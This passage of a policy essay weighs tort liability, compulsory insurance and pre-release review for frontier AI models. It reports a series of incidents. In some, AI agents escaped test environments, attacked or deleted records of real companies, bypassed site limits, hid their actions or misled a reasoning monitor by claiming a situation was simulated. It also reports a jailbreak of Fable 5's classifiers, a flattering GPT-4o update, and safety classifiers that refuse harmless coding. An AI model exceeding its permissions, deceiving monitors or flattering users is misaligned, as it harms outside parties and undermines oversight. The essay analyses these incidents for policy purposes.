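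The formula makes it hard for a developer to profit by reducing only the risk of small accidents. If the developer halved that risk but left the catastrophe just as likely, the award would double to $90 billion and the expected payment would stay the same. But, as Weil acknowledges, a developer that eliminated the small accidents completely would never pay punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained.

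### The Supreme Court's limits

An American court could not make a $45 billion award like this today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from risks that never materialised. A legislature could change both rules, but the constitutional limits on punitive damages would still apply.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against a car insurer. The insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, Curtis Campbell, and assured him that his assets were safe. He lost at trial, and the verdict was more than three times what his policy covered. Utah's highest court had approved the punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court declined to set a fixed limit but said that few punitive awards more than nine times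 the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. When compensation is already substantial, the limit may be an equal amount.

Weil's award would be 4,500 times the compensation. If it were nine times instead, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages for the $10 million accident. With a 1 in 100 chance of the accident each year, that would add $900,000 to the developer's expected annual payments, or 0.2% of the missing $450 million.

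Utah's court had used reasoning much like Weil's. It relied on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, and concluded that this justified a much larger award in the case that did reach court. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the one-in-50,000 figure had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered. It said a higher ratio might be justified if an injury is hard to detect, or if an especially outrageous act does little economic damage, though a $10 million loss is too large to fit the second exception.

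The U.S. Supreme Court added another obstacle in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), ruling that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A jury can consider harm that might have happened, but only to the plaintiff. The patients in Weil's clinical trial could therefore seek higher punitive damages because the AI might have killed them, but not because it might have killed millions of strangers.

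These limits are not absolute. A jury may still consider danger to the public when judging how badly the defendant behaved, and the punitive award in *Williams* survived at 97 times the compensatory damages, according to Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, from a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

Another case came closer to Weil's idea. According to ExxonMobil (2008), which was asking the Supreme Court to overturn the award, a jury ordered the company to pay $1 billion in punitive damages for harm to a $1.5 million industrial property, entirely because of the physical danger to other people. An appeals court cut this to $112 million and kept that figure after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Williams*. Juries are evidently willing to punish a near miss, but $112 million is about a four-hundredth of what Weil's formula requires in the example.

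Congress could avoid punitive damages by charging developers an annual fee for the risk of harm they could not pay for. But an official would then have to estimate that risk before any accident had revealed it, which is also much of what makes pre-deployment review difficult.

### Catastrophes without warning, and odds nobody knows

Even without the Supreme Court's limits, Weil's remedy would work in full only if the smaller accident were fairly likely. If its chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the award would have to be $450 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. If its chance were 1 in 10,000, the same as the catastrophe's, the award would have to be $4.5 trillion, more than the developer could pay. In this example, the smaller accident must be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe for the remedy to work in full.

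Weil told AXRP that the warnings do not have to happen, because developers will take care if they think one is likely. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if the people in charge expect warnings to be rare.

Some dangers probably do give warning. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. A biological weapon might give no warning, because the first successful use of a model to build one could be the catastrophe. There might also be no warning from a very capable model that hid its intentions until it could act on them.

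When a warning does come, the jury has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the formula gives anything from $4.5 billion to $450 billion. Weil would have evaluators estimate, for each route to disaster, whether the model could have taken it and how likely it was to do so. The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model.

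Weil is not very worried about jury errors here, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. Juries can therefore be imprecise as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little. That is mostly right, but very high awards don't fully offset very low ones, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If a jury were equally likely to award $50 billion or $1 trillion, the average award would be $525 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $275 billion.

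Weil also argues that regulation demands even more knowledge, since a regulator must know both how large a danger is and what to do about it. But a reviewer can sometimes identify a good precaution without knowing the odds. Keeping a model off the internet while testing its hacking skills makes sense whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### When insurance reduces the danger

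Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, and was still proposing this in a February talk at Harvard (2026). A founder who dismisses the risk would then have to convince an insurer that it is low, and the insurer's business depends on not underestimating it.

The law has to require this insurance because companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear.

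Compulsory insurance could greatly increase what a small developer expects to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up with $100 million sells an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $5 billion of damage to hospitals. Without insurance, the start-up can pay at most $100 million, so its expected cost is $100,000 a year. If it must insure against the full $5 billion, an accurate premium would be at least $5 million a year, or 50 times as much. The start-up could also lower its premium by making the agent safer, if the insurer could detect the improvement.

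*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance can lead companies to take less care if the insurer cannot see how careful they are. A company then pays the same premium whatever it does, and the insurer bears the loss. In that case it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of their own money, although this keeps out some small companies whose products are worth the risk.

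Trout, who works for an insurer of AI companies, studied when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. American car insurers did well by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In other industries, insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, or have encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that injure people other than a company's customers, since customers already put some pressure on companies to make products safe. He also cites evidence from environmental accidents that companies take more risks when bankruptcy limits their losses, and that compulsory insurance can help.

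Trout favours requiring frontier AI developers to insure only against catastrophes. One specialised insurer would provide the cover. Ideally, the developers would own it jointly and so have to pay for one another's disasters. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. These conditions seem sensible, but the insurer must also be able to pay.

Weil told AXRP in 2024 that the largest policies tend to cover up to around $10 billion. In the $5 trillion example, an insurer with that limit would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 million a year. That is hardly enough to justify a serious inspection of a frontier model. Like the developer, the insurer can lose only a small part of the total.

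The AI losses that companies can most easily insure against today are those a large developer could pay for itself. Tran reports that large insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors. Other insurers are backing away from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout says policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks.

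The American nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped its liability for an accident at the maximum insurance it could obtain. Reactor owners now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the $16 billion cap on reactor owners' liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. Owners have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap, except to protect their own plants and businesses. The United States also never relied on insurance alone, since operating a reactor requires a federal licence. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer contributors. If five developers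 each promised $50 billion, they could cover only 5% of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

### Proving which model did it

Even a wealthy developer can avoid paying if victims cannot connect its model to their injuries. This problem is easiest to fix when an agent runs on a company's own servers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

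Yao thinks courts should use an agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user authorised. In a case like this, the log should show that the user asked for introductions and that the agent chose the sponsorship without checking. Evidence that the agent strayed from its task suggests that the company behind it should be liable, while evidence that the user directed every step suggests that the user should be. Requiring companies to keep such logs would help many victims, although a stranger whose computer an agent has damaged may need a court order to see them.

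Misuse is harder to trace because criminals hide what they do. Suppose an attacker uses one model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, a second to write the attack and a third to trick an employee into opening it. Most American states would let the hospital collect its whole loss from any one developer that was legally responsible. In other states, each developer would owe only its own share. The first rule is much better for the hospital if two of the developers are bankrupt, but under either rule the hospital must prove that each developer it sues is responsible.

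Kierans and colleagues note that under nuclear law, an operator is liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant properly. A similar rule for AI would help when someone steals a poorly guarded model or gets past a weak filter, but not if investigators never found out which model the attacker had used.

Courts have occasionally let people sue without identifying the company that hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over DES, a drug that had harmed some daughters of women who, like her mother, took it while pregnant. She could not tell who had made her mother's pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This was reasonable because the pills were essentially identical. AI models are not equally safe, so under the same rule a careful developer with 40% of the market would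 have to pay for 40% of the damage done by a careless competitor's model.

Models with openly released weights combine several of these difficulties. One company might release a model, a second might remove its safeguards, and a third might sell the result as a hacking tool. The victim could sue all three, but the second might be anonymous and the third might have no money. The Future of Life Institute's rules on modified models would help only if the original developer can pay damages and is within the court's jurisdiction. Tran describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

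Other harms are spread over so many people that nobody can say who suffered because of AI. Suppose AI raises the number of frauds in a country from 100,000 to 130,000 a year. Each victim can show only a 23% chance that AI caused the fraud. American courts normally require more than 50%, so all 130,000 victims would lose their cases, even though AI caused 30,000 of the frauds.

A court could instead award each victim 23% of their loss. Developers would then pay roughly the right total, but someone would still have to divide that total among the developers. If each victim had lost $200, most would not sue unless lawyers combined their claims or a state attorney general sued for them. Weil told AXRP that lawsuits work better for concentrated injuries than for pollution, which a tax might handle better. This kind of fraud looks more like pollution.

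Tran considers pooled funds like those that compensate people injured by vaccines. Such a fund can pay victims without anyone having to decide which company was responsible. But it would give developers a reason to be careful only if those with safer models paid less into it, and then somebody would have to judge which models were safer.

### Where the objection holds

The table assumes that the largest developers are worth about $500 billion and that insurance stops at about $10 billion.

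| Harm | Does the objection hold? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay, and records show what its model did | No | Rules on keeping and disclosing logs |
| More than a small developer can pay, but under $10 billion | Only without compulsory insurance | Insurers that can inspect the model |
| $10 billion to $500 billion | Mostly for smaller developers | Minimum assets, or liability for a wealthy parent company |
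| Over $500 billion | Yes | Punitive damages after near misses, if the Constitution allowed them |
| An attack in which nobody can identify the model | Yes, at any size | Better records, though not for models people run privately |
| Small losses spread over millions of people | Often | Combined lawsuits, state enforcement or a fund |

The objection is therefore a very good reason not to depend on liability for an engineered epidemic, because the harm could exceed any company's wealth and investigators might never trace it to a model. There is little reason to give up on liability for harms such as a deleted database or a dangerous medical answer.

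Shavell includes direct safety regulation among the remedies, because a regulator can require a precaution even if the company could pay little for the harm afterwards. He also warns that a company that only has to follow safety rules may still go ahead with something too dangerous, because it does not bear the remaining risk. A reviewer who can refuse a release can deal with that problem too. The reviewer must recognise what the model can do before anyone has been hurt, but doesn't need to know who will misuse it.

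## Can reviewers find the danger before a model is released?

Reviewing a model before release can prevent a catastrophe only if the reviewer recognises the danger in time. Critics doubt that anyone can do this reliably, since nobody fully understands the models and developers replace them every few months. Events in 2025 and 2026 support this doubt more for some dangers than for others. Testers can measure fairly well whether a model can hack, but they are much worse at predicting what it will do in a situation they never thought to test.

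### What the examination involves

Reviewers usually start by testing what the model can do. To measure hacking skill, they often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the tester invents a company, sets up a computer for it and asks the model to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers normally switch off the filters that block hacking requests, to learn how much the model could do for someone who got past those filters. The results can change a company's plans. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so much better at finding software flaws, and offered one to the public only after building new safeguards.

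Reviewers next attack the model's safeguards. Many developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. A technique that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. Testers who find no universal jailbreak still cannot prove that none exists, and Anthropic thinks a fully resistant model is probably impossible. The company therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless, so that most jailbreaks unlock nothing worse than those. As a result, a programmer fixing ordinary code sometimes gets a refusal.

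Reviewers also test conduct, or how the model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. They might set a task that the model cannot finish without exceeding its permissions, then count how often it exceeds them. They can read the reasoning the model writes down as it works, although models don't write down everything. They can also restart a run from the middle with one piece of evidence changed to see whether the model acts differently. Conduct tests find real faults, and OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after poor results on them.

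### Why a pass is weak evidence

Some faults are so rare that a short review will probably miss them. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, a reviewer who runs *n* of them has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once. If a dangerous answer turns up once in 10,000 conversations, the reviewer has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 test conversations and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week with such a model, about 50,000 would get the dangerous answer each week.

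A reviewer can automate 30,000 conversations, so rarity alone need not prevent them from finding a danger. Knowing which conversations to run is harder, because customers connect a model to email, payment systems and other software the reviewer never saw, and give it jobs nobody had in mind during the review. The developer may also offer the same model in very different forms. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so reviewers learn little about the risk from Mythos 5 when the safeguards on Fable 5 do well.

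Models may also notice that they are being tested, and a common worry is that they will behave well because they suspect someone is watching. In 2026, Anthropic found a nearly opposite problem. Its models had accidentally reached the real internet during hacking exercises, and some of them wrote that they were in a simulation and carried on attacking. Anthropic concluded in a September 2026 report that this reasoning was biased. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

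Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, and this time they were right. A reviewer cannot easily tell whether these models would harm a real company as often or acted this way because they recognized that nothing was at stake.

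Capability can also rise between reviews. A reviewer who tested a company's public model in March may know very little about the one its engineers are using in June. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, and a reviewer who saw only products for sale might never have examined it. Short tests can miss problems too. The runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a reviewer who stopped each exercise after an hour would not have seen most of what happened.

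### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company could see the problem by April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how a flattering model update passed review. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

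The numbers would have misled an outside reviewer too. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably pushed the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. The trial then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result, which was much the same thing that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI had also made several other changes at once, and each looked useful by itself, so checking them separately would not have revealed the problem.

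An independent reviewer with no sales to gain from a popular update might have taken the testers more seriously. But the update might never have reached a reviewer. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A law that required a new review after every major change would have relied on OpenAI to recognise this change as major, and a law limited to catastrophic risks would not have covered flattery.

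Two days of ordinary use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the update in about a day. For a fault like this, watching the release closely and keeping the old version ready is probably more useful than another month of testing. But the case is a poor guide to the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing, such as a model giving out instructions for making a weapon, because nobody can withdraw those instructions.

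### Fable 5's nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the release, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

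Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. As Anthropic understood it, they had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

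Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

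Critics of review can fairly say that thousands of hours of testing missed something Amazon found within days of the launch. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the testers missed something unimportant, and the government's order was closer to wrongly blocking a model than to preventing harm. Anthropic had an interest in making that comparison, because it wanted its product back. CAISI's reported view supports the comparison, but according to Sexton, the administration never explained its decision, and the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in the earlier evaluations.

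The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability, since older models could do the same work, but probably high for ease of use, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. An official who looked only at ease of use could reasonably be alarmed. With an agreed scale, someone could have compared Fable 5 with the older models before switching it off, which might have taken a day or two.

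The order also gives some support to review after release, because the government acted within three days of the launch, far faster than any court would have awarded damages. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected that this standard, if applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases.

### Harm during the tests

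In 2026 several models caused harm before anyone had decided whether to release them. The best-known case is OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on July 21. Nine days later, after searching its own records, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta announced a similar case on August 5. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

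The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's and Google's models were in exercises run by an outside evaluator, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. Irregular said the same mistake caused Anthropic's first three incidents. In Google's exercise, the invented company also had the same name as a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real. Some of Anthropic's models did not stop, including one that identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise and deleted records.

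AISI, a government reviewer, also had trouble. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gives models access to the live internet and turns off some of their filters to see what malicious users could do with the models. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that in 19 of 122 attempts in late July, agents took unauthorised action on the internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

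A review that began when a company applied to release a model would have come too late to prevent these incidents, because they happened during the kind of testing that such a review depends on. Compulsory review would mean more testing, and so more chances for testing to go wrong. Irregular's mistake affected at least three developers, which is a danger of relying on a few specialised evaluators, although fixing it also protected all of them at once. Rules for safe testing would have helped much more than a decision about release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes steps to make testing safer, including systems that block a model's escape attempts as they happen.

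Safer tests may also be less informative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations. This protects people outside the company, but testers will see less of how Claude behaves on the real internet, where customers will use it.

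Anthropic could have had some warning about its later models if it had examined its records earlier. One of the four incidents in its September report occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence existed before that model was finished. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. Staff found it in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's search improved because an outsider was about to examine the records, which modestly supports outside review.

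Liability would work better for these incidents than for most harm from AI, because the victims know which developer to blame, the developer can pay, and transcripts show what its model did. Negligence looks like the most promising claim, since nobody had sold the models and a jury could understand that someone should have checked whether a hacking exercise was connected to the internet. The victims would still have to show a loss that the law recognises, which could be difficult if an intruder only copied some data.

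Victims also need to know that something happened. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, about two months after Gemini's break-ins, and the victim of the January incident presumably heard nothing from Anthropic until August at the earliest. Even then, the developer and the evaluator may blame each other. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Strict liability would let the victim collect from the developer before the developer and evaluator settle who was at fault. By early August, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in, a sensible first step, though any judgment is a long way off.

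### Money and time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's releases suggest how fast those institutions would need to move. In January 2026, the company was testing an early version of Opus 4.6. By early September, it also had Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, the model behind both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1, for a total of six models in about eight months, or roughly one every six weeks.

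Five developers working at that pace would produce about 43 models a year. The table shows what reviews of different lengths would require. Thirty days is the longest period of early access under the government's voluntary framework.

| Length of each review | Reviews under way at once | Newer models the developer has ready by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 or 4 | None |
| 45 days | 5 | One |
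| 60 days | 7 | One |
| 90 days | 10 or 11 | Two |

These figures are probably too high, because other companies may release models less often and a small update may not need a full review. A 90-day review still looks hard to sustain unless developers slow down or the law covers only large advances.

Money is even tighter, because CAISI's $15 million budget is only about $350,000 for each of 43 models, assuming it does nothing else. At $150 an hour, 3,000 hours of expert testing would cost $450,000 for one model, not counting computing power and managers. The $100 million a year that Sexton supports would allow about $2.3 million per model, enough for a serious examination. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A government office cannot do that, so it would need spare staff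 all year to cope with a busy month.

Reviewers can do more with their budgets by sharing work. James Lewis's essay for CEPA suggests Britain's AISI as a model or even a partner for the United States. Developers could also supply resources that reviewers lack. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to important models, a large amount of computing power and staff to work alongside them. This would save reviewers money, but a reviewer who depended on it would find it harder to test a company that stopped cooperating.

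### Examining a model more than once

Supporters of review can accept much of this and reply that a single examination just before release was never a good design. One alternative is to approve models in stages, and companies already do something similar voluntarily. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives some models to selected partners first.

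Early users help only with dangers they are likely to meet and report. A security firm with early access can judge well whether a model finds software flaws, but would be unlikely to notice that it flatters lonely people. OpenAI ran a small trial of its GPT-4o update before full release, and the trial made the company more confident in a bad update. Reviewers of a staged release would have to decide in advance what evidence should stop the next stage, and they should count complaints from expert testers as well as users' ratings.

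Under the continuous review that Sexton proposes, reviewers would examine a model throughout its development and after release. This would also help with what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma, the choice between making rules too early and making them too late, because reviewers who receive incident reports and test results all year can change their methods without waiting for a new law. OpenAI added flattery to its tests only after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic added misconfigured exercises only after its own incidents. A reviewer who saw both companies' records could have other companies test for the same faults.

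Automated monitors reduce the work this takes, but they have limits. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of its incidents, those designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Anyone relying on one AI system to check another needs to test whether the system being checked can mislead the checker.

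Reviewers can also work inside the company. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's month-long pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some involved escaping from a restricted environment or hiding what they had done. A reviewer who waited for a release application would have learned of these incidents late, if at all. The companies took part voluntarily, though, and reviewers would need a legal right to this access to keep it after a finding the companies disliked.

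Review inside a company also makes it easier to judge the developer's argument as well as its model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) examined this argument using some unpublished material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR did not need to find a danger to reach that conclusion. Where the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, such a finding could be enough to delay a release.

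That answers part of the objection that reviewers cannot know enough, because the developer would have to supply the missing knowledge. But a reviewer who demanded firm proof of good conduct could hold back every frontier model, including those that would do no harm. Anthropic itself says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. A more workable rule would ask for strong evidence on the few irreversible dangers, and accept weaker evidence where the developer can watch the model and withdraw it within days.

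## What changes when the reviewed party is a company

The review boards described earlier mostly judge scientists who need grants, a university post and a journal to publish in. A frontier developer may need none of these. It can often choose who reviews it, it loses sales while it waits, and it can afford to fight a refusal. Some of these differences favour review and others favour liability.

### Where a review board gets its power

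An American review board can stop a study mainly because other institutions insist on the board's approval. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, requires that approval for research that the government funds or conducts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for trials of drugs and devices, whoever pays. Research outside both sets of rules can usually go ahead without a board. GAO's example is a privately funded test of a new surgical technique.

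Facebook exposed this gap in 2014, when one of its data scientists and two academics published an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had left some positive or negative posts out of these users' feeds, without telling them, to see whether their own posts would change. The users' posts changed very slightly. Cornell University's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had gathered the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

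In 2002, Maryland passed a law that requires anyone experimenting on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds the research. Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken this law, but the state does not appear to have brought a case. Alexander did not know whether a government could require review boards without making them a condition of its funding. Maryland's law suggests that it can, though such a law changes little if nobody enforces it.

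Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers under its power over interstate commerce, which is also the basis of drug approval. The duty would have to apply to anyone who trains or releases a frontier model, not just to recipients of federal money, since a developer can turn that money down. The law would also have to let the reviewer see unreleased models, make it illegal to release one without approval, and let an official or a court stop a developer that did so anyway.

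A president acting alone can do much less. The government could make review a condition of its contracts, which is close to how review boards work now, but a developer could avoid review by giving up the contracts. The export control order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

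A new law would also have to survive legal challenges. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has expected clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a major new power, so a law that vaguely tells an agency to make AI safe might not let it require licences. Developers could argue that a model's output is speech and that requiring a licence is censorship, a question courts have not settled.

A bill that gave private verifiers final authority over AI models could also face a legal objection that has already defeated another law. In 2022 an appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write safety rules for horse racing, because the federal agency overseeing that body could not change the rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the agency the power to change them.

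Liability needs no new legal authority, because a developer can be liable for negligence whether or not it takes federal money or wants anyone's approval. This gives liability an advantage while review remains voluntary, but a licensing law would remove most of that advantage.

### Companies that choose their own reviewer

Drug companies often send their studies to an independent review board, a private organisation that reviews research for a fee. According to GAO, these boards reviewed 25% of research on certain new drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two private equity-backed firms, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021. The record of these boards is a useful guide because the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on private verifiers.

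GAO had tested the market in an undercover investigation, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They then sent their plan to three independent boards that required relatively little initial paperwork.

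Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast believed the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

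One approval from three boards is too little data to estimate a failure rate, and the other two boards did well. But a company that chooses its own reviewer needs only one approval. If each board had a one in three chance of passing a bad study, and judged it independently, a company willing to try three boards would get it approved about 70% of the time. The FDA once considered making companies tell each board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it thought companies rarely shopped around for approval. A rule like that would add very little work for AI, where there will be few verifiers and few models.

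The investigators also set up a fake review board, with only a mailbox as its office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The fake board could have let the surgery go ahead at that clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates. When the investigators registered the board anyway, the federal health department accepted it. The department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and did not check whether the information submitted was true. Licensing AI verifiers would likewise offer little protection if the licensing office had no time to investigate them.

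In CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, Coast said it had discovered the fraud itself on March 6, 2009. By then its members had already approved the study. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter in April, and within weeks the company announced it would shut down, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported. Exposure can evidently put a careless reviewer out of business quickly, but in this case it took an investigation to expose the carelessness.

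Defenders of hired boards say they are faster and no less safe. The evidence on speed is fairly good. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to approve a study, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. Independent boards can pay their members and often meet every week. The clinical researcher quoted earlier on neglected blood tests, an Astral Codex Ten reader, says that university boards take at least twice as long. Small clinics can switch to another hired board if the first is slow, which gives these boards a reason not to obstruct research needlessly.

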